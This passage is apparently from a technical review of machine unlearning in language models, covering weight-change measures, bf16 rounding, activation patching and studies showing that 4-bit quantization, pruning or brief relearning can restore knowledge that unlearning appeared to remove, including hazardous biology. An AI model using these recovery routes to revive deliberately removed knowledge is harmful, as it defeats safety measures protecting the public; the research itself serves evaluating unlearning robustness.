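All three models started from the same loss, so the difference doesn't come from how well they fitted the images. The noisiest data was forgotten fastest, but the gap between the other two is smaller than the variation between runs.

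The theoretical evidence for a link to memorisation is weaker than the experimental evidence. The theory compares upper bounds on the coherence of very noisy and very clean data, and these bounds differ by at most a factor of two, before accounting for unknown constants. It also counts any escape from the original minimum as successful unlearning, even if the model then performs badly on the retained data. None of the evidence comes from language models, and Chang and Khanna leave word-for-word memorisation in language models as an open question.

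The theory may be compatible with the results on frequency, even though frequent facts are the ones a model knows best, because "memorisation" here means fitting details that no other example shares. A fact that appears in thousands of documents probably has much in common with other text, so the theory could also predict that it resists forgetting. No experiment has measured coherence for frequent and rare facts in a language model.

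Chew and colleagues used two vision-language models to compare knowledge from pretraining with knowledge from fine-tuning. They matched real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented material. Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. If text-only models behave the same way, the pace of a TOFU run is a poor guide to how long it takes to remove pretrained knowledge.

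They also prove a result about the cost of forgetting. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost to other knowledge can be zero, because one can return to the weights from before fine-tuning. This also discards everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, so it wouldn't solve TOFU, where the retained authors come from the same round of training. For pretrained knowledge, lowering the target score by $\gamma$ costs at least

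$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

in the score on other knowledge. A bound of this form follows if $K$ limits how fast the target score can change as the weights move, $\varepsilon_0$ limits the initial slope of the other score, and $\mu$ is the least curvature with which that score falls away. It is positive only when $\gamma$ is larger than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$. It also needs the other score to fall in every direction the weights might take, which is a strong condition for a model with billions of weights, where many changes may leave that score almost untouched.

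## Measuring how far the weights moved and whether the change survives compression

Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones gives ΔW, which has one number for every weight in the model. Any summary of these billions of numbers loses information, and the common summaries also depend on training settings unrelated to forgetting.

### Measures of the change

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
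|---|---|---|
| Total (L2) distance | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta w_i^2}$ | It grows with the number of weights, so it can't compare models of different sizes |
| Relative distance | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert/\lVert W_0\rVert$ | Large weights dominate the denominator and can hide big relative changes to small ones |
| Mean change per weight | $\frac1d\sum_i\lvert\Delta w_i\rvert$ | Many small changes and a few large ones look the same |
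| Share of weights changed | Fraction with $\Delta w_i\neq 0$ | It ignores size and depends on the number format |
| Singular values of ΔW | $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ for each matrix | They don't show whether real text uses the directions that changed |

Here $W_0$ denotes the original weights and $d$ is the number of weights. Instead of the mean, some papers use the root mean square (RMS), which is the L2 distance divided by $\sqrt d$.

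The fraction of weights that changed and the RMS change over all weights can each mislead when reported alone. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, unlearned MUSE's news articles with NPO and a retain loss. In one version of the run, 17% of the weights changed, and the RMS change over all weights was 0.000087. In another, 71% changed, and the RMS change was 0.00011. The second model therefore moved further overall, but the RMS change among only the weights that changed was larger in the first, at about 0.00021 compared with 0.00013.

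The singular values of ΔW show whether the weight changes are concentrated in a few directions or spread across many. Each value is the strength of one direction, and the largest is the most that ΔW can change the matrix's output for any input of length 1. For example, an RMS change of 0.000025 in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix gives an L2 distance of 0.10. If the whole change lies in one direction, the largest singular value is also 0.10. If the changes are independent random noise, it is only about 0.003, even though the first four measures can be identical in the two cases.

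Abro and Tahir's *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) suggests that the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning has a few large singular values and many small ones that look like random noise. For a square matrix, they discard everything below about 2.9 times the median singular value. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this preserved 97% of the performance on the trained task and undid 81% of the damage to other abilities. They didn't test unlearning, where the same filter would show whether the forgetting also survives when only the large singular values are kept.

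*Behemoth* (2026) counts how many directions capture 95% of a weight change. After a single edit to a small model whose matrices have rank 256, fewer than 40 directions were enough. But the count depended on which parts of the model the researchers trained, even when the outcomes were similar. The paper concludes that the count is a poor guide to how many directions an edit needs.

### What training settings do to the measures

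With Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves per step. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simplified AdamW moves every weight up or down by the learning rate $\eta$, regardless of the size of its gradient. After $T$ steps, a weight has moved by $\eta T$ if its gradient kept the same sign and by roughly $\eta\sqrt T$ if the sign varied at random. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 100 steps, these distances are 0.001 and 0.0001. Real Adam steps are often smaller because the optimizer averages gradients that partly cancel. Still, a tenfold higher learning rate moves the weights roughly ten times as far at first, whether or not the model forgets anything.

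The optimizer also affects the singular values. Muon, one of the alternatives Choi and colleagues tried, gives all directions of the gradient about the same strength, so flatter singular values may be unrelated to the forgotten material. The optimizer can also affect how well unlearning works. With GradDiff on a three-billion-weight Llama and TOFU's 10% split, replacing AdamW with an optimizer called SOAP raised a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility from 0.38 to 0.61. With NPO the score barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73.

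Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict ΔW to the form $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) therefore measures the change as the L2 norm of $BA$ times $\alpha/r$. LoRA limits the rank of ΔW to at most $r$, so measuring a low rank afterwards gives no new information, but ΔW can still alter nearly every weight in the matrix. Adapters usually train at higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles ΔW for the same $A$ and $B$.

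The number format may matter most. Many trainers keep the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the value. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight changed by 0.00001 rounds back to its old value, and repeated steps of that size don't add up. At a learning rate of 0.00001, only weights smaller than about 0.004 normally move.

Yuan and Yuan found this behaviour by default, on a single GPU, in five of the seven public unlearning repositories they examined. In the trainers for MUSE and OpenUnlearning it left 83% to 95% of the weights unchanged. They compared it with two remedies, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights or using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average step is right. These are results for NPO on TOFU with a one-billion-weight Llama, using the same data order and learning rate:

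| Weight storage | Weights changed | RMS change | Forget answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit copy | 61% | 0.000073 | 4.5% |
| bf16, ordinary rounding | 9% | 0.000030 | 22.8% |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 73% | 0.000126 | 4.0% |

The weights moved 1.7 times as far in the stochastic run as in the 32-bit run, but the amount of forgetting was about the same. Much of the extra distance was rounding noise, since two stochastic runs with different random seeds produced weight changes with a cosine similarity of only 0.29. Distance doesn't measure forgetting, though it may still help predict relearning.

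### Compression as a check

People often compress models to save memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Neither method uses the forget set, so if an unlearned model starts producing forgotten answers after compression, the unlearned weights must still have contained that information.

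Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that proposed NPO, first reported this effect at length in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They ran unlearning on both of MUSE's datasets and rounded the resulting models' weights to 8 and 4 bits. The scores below are for the news articles, where the base model was Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Reciting, full precision | Reciting, 4-bit | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4-bit |
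|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| NPO with KL term | 16.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |

After rounding to 4 bits, the unlearned models scored close to the original model rounded to 4 bits. GradDiff's score on retained questions also recovered, from 34.2 to 47.7, compared with 48.2 for the compressed original. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit rounding errors, gave nearly the same results as plain 4-bit rounding.

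The paper's main result is that methods with a retain term kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. This comparison overstates the rise, because the 4-bit figures seem to be relative to the original model's score after compression. In the paper's main example, gradient ascent with a KL term on the Harry Potter novels, the share rises from 13% to 89%. The 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the original model's 4-bit score. Dividing by its full-precision score of 99.8 would give 76%. On the news task, even the retrained reference model gets 36% of the original's recitation score, so the baseline there is well above zero. The recovery is still large after these corrections.

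Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned content after 4-bit compression to small weight changes. Low learning rates and retain terms keep the unlearned weights so close to the originals that both round to the same 4-bit values. Their remedy uses a higher learning rate on the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. On the Harry Potter task, for NPO with a retain loss, it cut the recitation score at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0, but the score on retained questions fell from 53.2 to 43.2.

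### A replication on TOFU

In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety research repeated the test on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B and added pruning. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer on the forget set. This was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for the retrained reference.

| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
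| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Pruning the smallest fifth of the weights brought GradDiff's forget answers almost back to their original probability and raised model utility from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the reference's 0.648. The remaining weights still held the answers, so GradDiff had clearly suppressed them.

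The replication also measured the average change in each type of module, normalized in a way the write-up doesn't explain. It measured overlap with low-magnitude weights by counting how many of the most-changed weights were among the smallest 10% of all weights. The overlap is scaled so that 1 is the level expected by chance and 10 is the maximum.

| Module | Change ×10⁻⁵: GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU | Overlap: GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
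|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down | 2.5 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| MLP gate/up | 2.3 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Attention query, key, value | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Attention output | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

In the MLP down-projections, 76% of the weights that GradDiff changed most were among the smallest tenth, which helps explain why pruning undid the forgetting. SimNPO's changes were about twice as large as GradDiff's, which the write-up gives as the reason SimNPO resisted 4-bit quantization.

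This is weaker evidence than a full study. The write-up gives one result per setting and misstates the size of TOFU, listing 450 authors instead of 200 and 900 forget pairs instead of 400. The scores come from a standard code base, so the error may be only in the description.

The 4-bit format's label is also doubtful. The write-up lists it as NF4, which has closely spaced levels near zero. When Yuan and Yuan ran GradDiff on the same base model, the forget probability rose from 2.2% to only 7.2% under NF4, but to 62.7% under FP4, another 4-bit format. The replication's 67.2% is much closer to the FP4 result. The compression library used in the replication defaults to FP4, so a missing setting could explain the difference, though the training runs may have differed too.

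### Studies that find less recovery

Other results don't support a stable ranking of methods. SimNPO was the most robust of the three methods on TOFU, and RMU was fragile. But on MUSE's news task, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised SimNPO's recitation score by 29.6 points to 37.6 and lowered RMU's by 5.4 points.

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tried to stop 4-bit rounding from restoring unlearned content in Llama-2-7B on MUSE, but they barely reproduced the problem. Under ordinary full training, NPO with a retain loss scored 26.9 for reciting the news articles before rounding and 23.9 after. GradDiff on the Harry Potter novels had stopped reciting completely, and its score stayed at 0.0 after rounding. Some of the other baselines had hardly forgotten anything, so there was little to recover.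 The adapters therefore mainly helped utility. For NPO with a retain loss on the novels, the score on retained questions at 4 bits was 58.1 with adapters and 50.2 without.

*RepSelect* (2026) reports an average answer probability of 2.0% on hazardous biology after unlearning with its method and 1.9% after conversion to NF4, while the original model scored 14.7% in the same format. *KUDA* (2026) also found no consistent recovery for its method on MUSE and WMDP. These results deserve some caution because each paper tested its own method, but they show that 4-bit compression doesn't always reverse unlearning.

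### Does rounding erase small changes?

A simple example can test the usual explanation. Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and the 4-bit levels are evenly spaced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues divide the largest weight by 8 to get the step between levels, which gives 0.0125. Unlearning moves each weight by 0.000025, so a weight rounds to a new level only if it started within 0.000025 of the boundary it moves toward. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, 0.000025/0.0125, or 0.2%, of them change level.

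Rounding preserves the average change, even though 99.8% of the weights round to the same value as before. Each weight in the other 0.2% jumps by a full 0.0125, which is 500 times its real change, so the average over all the weights is still 0.002 × 0.0125 = 0.000025.

Yuan and Yuan state the general result. If a weight moves by $\delta$, the step is $q$ with $|\delta|<q$, and the starting position within the step is random and independent of $\delta$, the change after rounding has

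$$\text{mean } \delta, \qquad \text{variance } q|\delta|-\delta^2$$

In the example the standard deviation is about 0.00056, or 22 times the change, so the noise hides the change in any single weight. Summed over $n$ weights, the change grows in proportion to $n$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the ratio of change to noise is about $\sqrt{n|\delta|/q}$. This ratio is about 3 for a row of 4,096 weights and about 180 for a square matrix with 4,096 rows. Rounding therefore erases a small, even change in most weights but makes a few weights jump far enough to keep the average change the same.

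The 8-bit results support the same conclusion. The 8-bit step in this example is 0.00078, so only about 3% of the weights round to a different value than before unlearning. Yet the forgetting survived 8-bit rounding in both the original study and the replication.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, defend the simpler account. They found that typical weight changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 levels and concluded that the changes "round to zero". If that were literally true, the original and unlearned models would be identical after compression, and all the forgetting would disappear. They report that compression raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by at most 0.07. Within selected layers, their remedy enlarges every change smaller than the narrowest gap to the width of that gap, which they say guarantees that each weight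 moves to a new level. But NF4's levels are further apart for larger weights, so a change of that size can leave a larger weight at its original level.

### Changes confined to small weights

The averaging argument assumes that weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, and bf16 training can break that assumption. In the example, every weight between −0.00625 and 0.00625 rounds to zero at 4 bits. With a learning rate of 0.00001, only weights below about 0.0039 in magnitude can change in bf16, and Yuan and Yuan prove that these weights stay below that limit as long as each step is small enough. All the changed weights then round to zero both before and after unlearning, so 4-bit rounding erases the change. At 8 bits the same weights span about ten levels, so the change survives.

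To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the trainer stored the weights. They stopped each run on MUSE's news task at a moderate level of forgetting and averaged the recitation scores over three seeds:

| Storage during unlearning | Full precision | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, ordinary rounding | 9.1 | 34.0 | 14.4 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 10.8 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| 32-bit copy | 12.7 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

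The large recovery under FP4 appeared only with ordinary bf16 rounding. FP4 is especially prone to this recovery because a wide range of weights rounds to its values nearest zero.

A second experiment unlearned TOFU from a one-billion-weight model in 32-bit precision instead of bf16, and allowed only about 9% of the weights to change. Quantizing to FP4 raised the forget probability by 26.2 percentage points when these were the smallest weights, but lowered it by about one point when they were random or large weights. In related runs, pruning the smallest 20% of the weights raised the probability by 39.4 points for the model whose small weights had changed and by less than one point for the others. Which weights change therefore affects whether unlearning survives compression, whatever number format is used in training.

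The size of the weight changes also matters. In one series of bf16 runs, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the recovery under FP4 from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although more than 99% of the changed weights were still small ones.

The precision in which weights are stored may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. OpenUnlearning keeps its weights in bf16 on one GPU but uses a 32-bit copy when launched on several, so the same method can look fragile on one GPU and robust on several. The replication's overlap figures match what bf16 freezing would produce, so they may reflect the trainer more than where GradDiff changes the weights.

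### Separating lost signal from added noise

Forgotten answers could return because rounding weakened the change or because rounding errors disturbed whatever was suppressing them. Let $\Delta Q$ be the difference between the compressed unlearned weights and the compressed original weights. Yuan and Yuan measure how much of the change survives along its own direction:

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\Delta Q,\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2}$$

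A value of 1 means that the change kept its full strength, and 0 means that rounding removed it. The value was at least 0.997 for a Gemma model unlearned with stochastic rounding, so the averaging argument holds in a real network. It was 0.175 under FP4 for the model in which only the smallest weights could change, so rounding removed most of that change.

Rounding noise may matter more in *DurableUn* (2026), where Khan and Sohel rounded LoRA adapters to 4 bits but didn't round the base model. GradDiff's forget accuracy on TOFU rose from 0.008 to 0.151. The rounding step depended on the size of the adapter's own weights, so the unlearning change can't simply have been too small to survive rounding. Khan and Sohel argue that unlearning leaves the model at a point where small disturbances sharply alter the forget loss. Forget accuracy didn't recover when they merged the adapters into the model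 before converting it to NF4.

The 8-bit results, however, suggest a fault in the tests. NPO failed to unlearn in this setup, with a forget accuracy of 0.636 at full precision and 0.613 at 4 bits, yet its accuracy at 8 bits was 0.000. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 4 bits, so it shouldn't reduce accuracy more.

A direct experiment would compare the compressed unlearned model with three other models:

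- the compressed original plus the exact ΔW, which has rounding errors in the underlying weights but an intact change;
- the full-precision original plus $\rho\,\Delta W$, which has a weakened change and no rounding errors;
- the full-precision unlearned model plus random noise as large as the rounding errors.

Lost signal is enough to explain the recovery if the answers return in the second model, and noise is enough if they return in the third. The retain loss would have to stay low in each model.

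Yuan and Yuan built the first of these models for one bf16 run on TOFU. With NPO and FP4, restoring the exact change lowered the forget probability from 27.6% to 17.9% and left the retain probability at about 30%. The recovery therefore came from how rounding altered the change, not from errors in the underlying weights. With GradDiff, the forget probability fell from 34.9% to 4.3%, but the retain probability also fell, from 37.5% to 6.5%, so general damage to the model could explain the lower forget probability.

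## Finding which layers changed and what they still encode

The size of ΔW doesn't show where in the model the forgetting happens. Papers that try to locate it often merge three questions: which layers' weights changed, which layers' activations changed, and which layers still hold the information the model needs to answer. The layers can differ for each question, even within the same run.

A layer's activations depend only on the weights up to that layer, so if unlearning changes only layer 30, the activations at earlier layers stay the same. But a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. Suppose a change to layer 5 alters that layer's output by 1%, and each of the next 25 layers enlarges the difference by 10%. At layer 30 the difference is 10.8%, even though the weights of those 25 layers haven't changed. When activations diverge late in the model, the cause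 can therefore be a change to the late layers or an early change that grew across several layers.

### Weight changes in each layer

Layers can be compared by computing the relative distance $\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert/\lVert W_l\rVert$ for each matrix separately. Attention and MLP matrices need separate curves because their shapes and typical weights differ.

Adam tends to flatten these curves, so a layer that causes the forgetting and an unrelated layer can end up with similar norms. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the knowledge evenly across its layers.

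A more useful curve shows how much the weight change alters each matrix's output on real text. If $h$ is the matrix's input, the relative change in its output is $\lVert\Delta W_l h\rVert/\lVert W_l h\rVert$. When this ratio is much higher on forget text than on retain text, the change in that layer mainly affects the forget material.

RMU's loss uses the activations at one layer, which the designer chooses in advance, so no gradient reaches the later layers and their weights don't change. According to *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), RMU's developers chose this layer by hyperparameter search. A map of ΔW for an RMU model therefore shows the designer's choice and doesn't show where the model stored the facts. Whatever the later layers stored about the forget set is still in their weights.

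### Comparing activations

The usual procedure is to run the original and the unlearned model on the same texts and compare their activations at each layer. The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the two activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Cosine similarity is insensitive to small changes. The 10.8% difference in the example would still give a cosine of 0.994 if it were at right angles to the original activation. Activations for unrelated questions also tend to have high cosine similarity, so the curve needs a baseline from mismatched pairs. The relative distance, $\lVert\Delta h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, makes early changes much easier to see.

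Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations for a set of texts vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between this direction in the original model and the corresponding direction in the unlearned one. The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so −1 and 1 describe the same axis, although Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, interpret a value near −1 as a reversal. The measure is also unstable when the activations vary almost equally along two directions, because a tiny change can then swap their order.

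Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether the same pairs of texts have similar activations in both models. Subtract the average activation in each model, then let $K_X$ and $K_Y$ be the tables of dot products between every pair of texts. CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

It is 1 when the two tables match up to a constant factor and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common.

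CKA, PCA similarity and cosine similarity can disagree. Rotating every activation by 90 degrees leaves CKA at 1 but reduces the cosine between each question's old and new activations to 0. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves both CKA and PCA similarity at 1, because both begin by subtracting the average. A shared shift like this could be how a model suppresses an answer, so CKA can stay high even when suppression succeeds. CKA can also be low when the knowledge is intact but the model represents it differently.

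### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation still contains usable information. It copies one layer's activation from one model into another as the second model processes the same text, then measures how the probability of the correct answer changes.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built a score from this procedure. It uses the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference:

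1. Give the original model a forget question together with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the words that state the fact, such as a name or a title.
2. At one layer, replace the original model's activations at the positions that predict these words with the reference's activations. The resulting fall in log-probability, $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ref}}$, measures what the original has at that layer and the reference lacks.
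3. Repeat this for every layer, and discard layers where the fall is 0.05 or less.
4. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}}$.

If the fact is gone from a layer, the unlearned model's activations should do as much harm as the reference's. The score averages the ratio of the two falls, limited to between 0 and 1, and gives more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ref}}$:

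$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\mathrm{ref}}\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ref}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations, and 1 means that it can't recover the fact any better from them than from the reference model's activations.

In one example, Lee, Kim and Jo tested a one-billion-weight Llama trained to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, "historical fiction". At layer 11, the reference model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.838, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.088. About nine-tenths of the information at that layer had therefore survived, and the overall depth score was 0.209. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, gave a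 score of 0.801 for the same example. They explain that unlearning can shift activations so that the output matrix no longer decodes them correctly, although the original model's remaining layers still can.

They tested the score on 30 models trained with TOFU's 10% forget set and 30 trained without it. The table shows how well four internal measures separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

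| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.971 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 |
| Fisher information (average squared gradient per weight) | 0.712 |
| CKA with the reference | 0.648 |

The score also seems to have a sensible scale. Models of the same size trained without a tenth or half of the forget set scored 0.15 and 0.50, respectively. The best boundary between the two groups was 0.77, and most of the common methods scored below it. In the configurations that did best on the usual tests, GradDiff scored 0.52, NPO 0.62, RMU 0.67 and SimNPO 0.74.

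Averages can hide large differences between kinds of facts. In a model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions had an average depth of 0.62, but names, book titles and descriptions stayed at 0.05 or below. The yes-or-no group has 21 of the 361 examples but accounts for nearly half of the overall score of 0.08. Without it, the score would be about 0.04.

High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. Because the score is capped at 1, a badly damaged model can score as well as a successfully unlearned one, so the retain loss is needed to rule out general damage. The score also gives more weight to layers near the output, where the difference between original and reference is largest. In the "historical fiction" example, $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ref}}$ was 0.053 at layer 7 and 1.713 at layer 15, the model's last layer. Almost no computation remains between the patched activation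 at layer 15 and the output, so patching there is close to testing the unlearned model's own answer.

Patching has a more basic limit because it tests only what a model computes on a given input. Suppose unlearning damages an early layer that identifies the author, while a later layer still stores the author's birthplace in its weights. The damaged layer no longer triggers the later one, so the birthplace is missing from the activations and the depth score is high. Further training could repair the early layer and bring the answer back.

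*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for this kind of stored knowledge. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed "value vectors", each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary, Hong, Zou and colleagues restored parts of the original model and found that unlearning had changed the coefficients in the final layers but not the value vectors, so the model still held the knowledge but had stopped retrieving it. In the 2026 replication on TOFU, however, GradDiff changed the matrices that contain the value vectors about as much as it changed the other modules. Evidently, a change of similar size can matter much more in one part of the model than in another.

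If no retrained reference exists, steps 1 and 4 still give a ranking. Across 150 unlearned models, ranking by the average $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}}$ correlated at 0.994 with ranking by the full score. Without the reference, however, it is unclear how large a fall would count as removal.

Kim and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, taking activations from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on all of TOFU and putting them into a reference model that had never seen the 5% forget set. On its own, the reference model correctly predicted 61% of the answer tokens, presumably the words that any such answer would contain. With a patched activation, it predicted all of them. The patch often began to work at an intermediate layer, which varied widely from token to token. This is more useful to know than that it worked at the last layer, which is unsurprising because only the final step to the output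 remains.

### Late divergence across languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to find where activations change. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the facts in one language at a time. They then unlearned the facts about 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, mostly by training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

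In Qwen, unlearning changed the activations for a question only slightly in the early and middle layers, but they diverged from their original values in the later ones. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning left retrieval largely intact and mainly affected the layers that turn an internal representation into words in a particular language.

Their evidence supports suppression better than it supports this location. An early change that grows would produce the same curve, since it would barely affect cosine similarity at first. Forgetting also spread between languages in a way that fits poorly with a purely language-specific effect. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 out of 100 when Xiang and colleagues asked about them in English. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44, so the change must affect something the two languages share.

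In PCA plots of the same activations, those from before and after unlearning formed separate clusters for Chinese questions as early as layer 10. The activations after unlearning also stayed apart from those of the base model, which had never seen any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues take this separation from the base model as a sign that the knowledge remains, but a perfectly unlearned model would also differ from the base model because it would still know the other 99% of the authors. A model fine-tuned only on the retained authors would be a fairer comparison.

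In the strongest result, Xiang and colleagues trained a model to unlearn a different group of authors, recorded the average shift this caused in the activations at each layer, and subtracted that shift from the activations of the model that had unlearned the original group. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random vectors of the same size restored much less. The shift came from other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget set. Even so, a shared shift was hiding much of the knowledge, and CKA and PCA similarity do not detect a shift that is the same for every question.

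### The reversibility study

Xu and colleagues asked whether internal measurements can predict which forgetting is reversible. In their main experiments, they trained Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to forget paper abstracts and computer code. They applied up to 100 unlearning requests one after another, then briefly fine-tuned the model on all the forgotten texts.

They call forgetting reversible if this relearning nearly restores the original forget accuracy, and catastrophic if retain accuracy collapses as well. Their mean PCA distance measures how far the average activation moves within the plane of the original model's two main directions, averaged over layers. These results are for gradient ascent after 100 requests. The original model had 78.9% forget accuracy and 65.5% retain accuracy.

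| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned | Retain accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model looked ruined but recovered almost completely. At the highest rate it never recovered, but it had also lost the retained material, so the run destroyed the model rather than successfully unlearning. Accuracy after unlearning (9.1% versus 0.0%) is of little use in predicting whether the model will recover, but the PCA distance is more than ten times larger in the run that failed to recover.

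The distance is hard to compare between models or methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at 5×10⁻⁶ produced a distance of 2.6, and relearning raised forget accuracy from 0.0% to 77.2%. NPO at 6×10⁻⁵ produced a smaller distance, 1.3, yet relearning raised forget accuracy to only 43.6%. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40. Typical activation sizes differ between models, and the measure doesn't correct for this. It also excludes movement outside the chosen plane.

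#### Changes near the output

After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate cut forget accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4%, but PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 in every layer. Xu and colleagues explain such cases by noting that small changes in the logits can strongly affect output probabilities. Weights in the last layers affect the logits almost directly, so a minor change there can replace the most likely token while leaving the internal representations nearly intact, and a little training can undo it. When larger changes occur in many layers, each layer receives distorted input from the one before and distorts it further, which Xu and colleagues offer as the reason some runs can't recover.

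The argument makes changes in the late layers a plausible cause, but it doesn't show that the decisive changes are there. Xu and colleagues don't measure the weight change in each layer, and the small dips they found in PCA similarity were in the first layers as well as the last. Restoring the original weights in only the last few layers of the unlearned model would test the account directly. If that brought accuracy back and restoring the same number of early layers did not, the decisive changes would be near the output.

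#### What relearning can prove

Relearning on the forget set can teach the model those texts again. The relearned models reached 80.8% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 78.9% for the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have helpfully reorganised the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the test material again. Fine-tuning the original model on the same texts would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

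Their comparison of training data is more informative. After gradient ascent at 6×10⁻⁶, forget accuracy was 0.0%. Fine-tuning on one of three kinds of text, with the amount given as a share of the forget set's size, raised it to these levels:

| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
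| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

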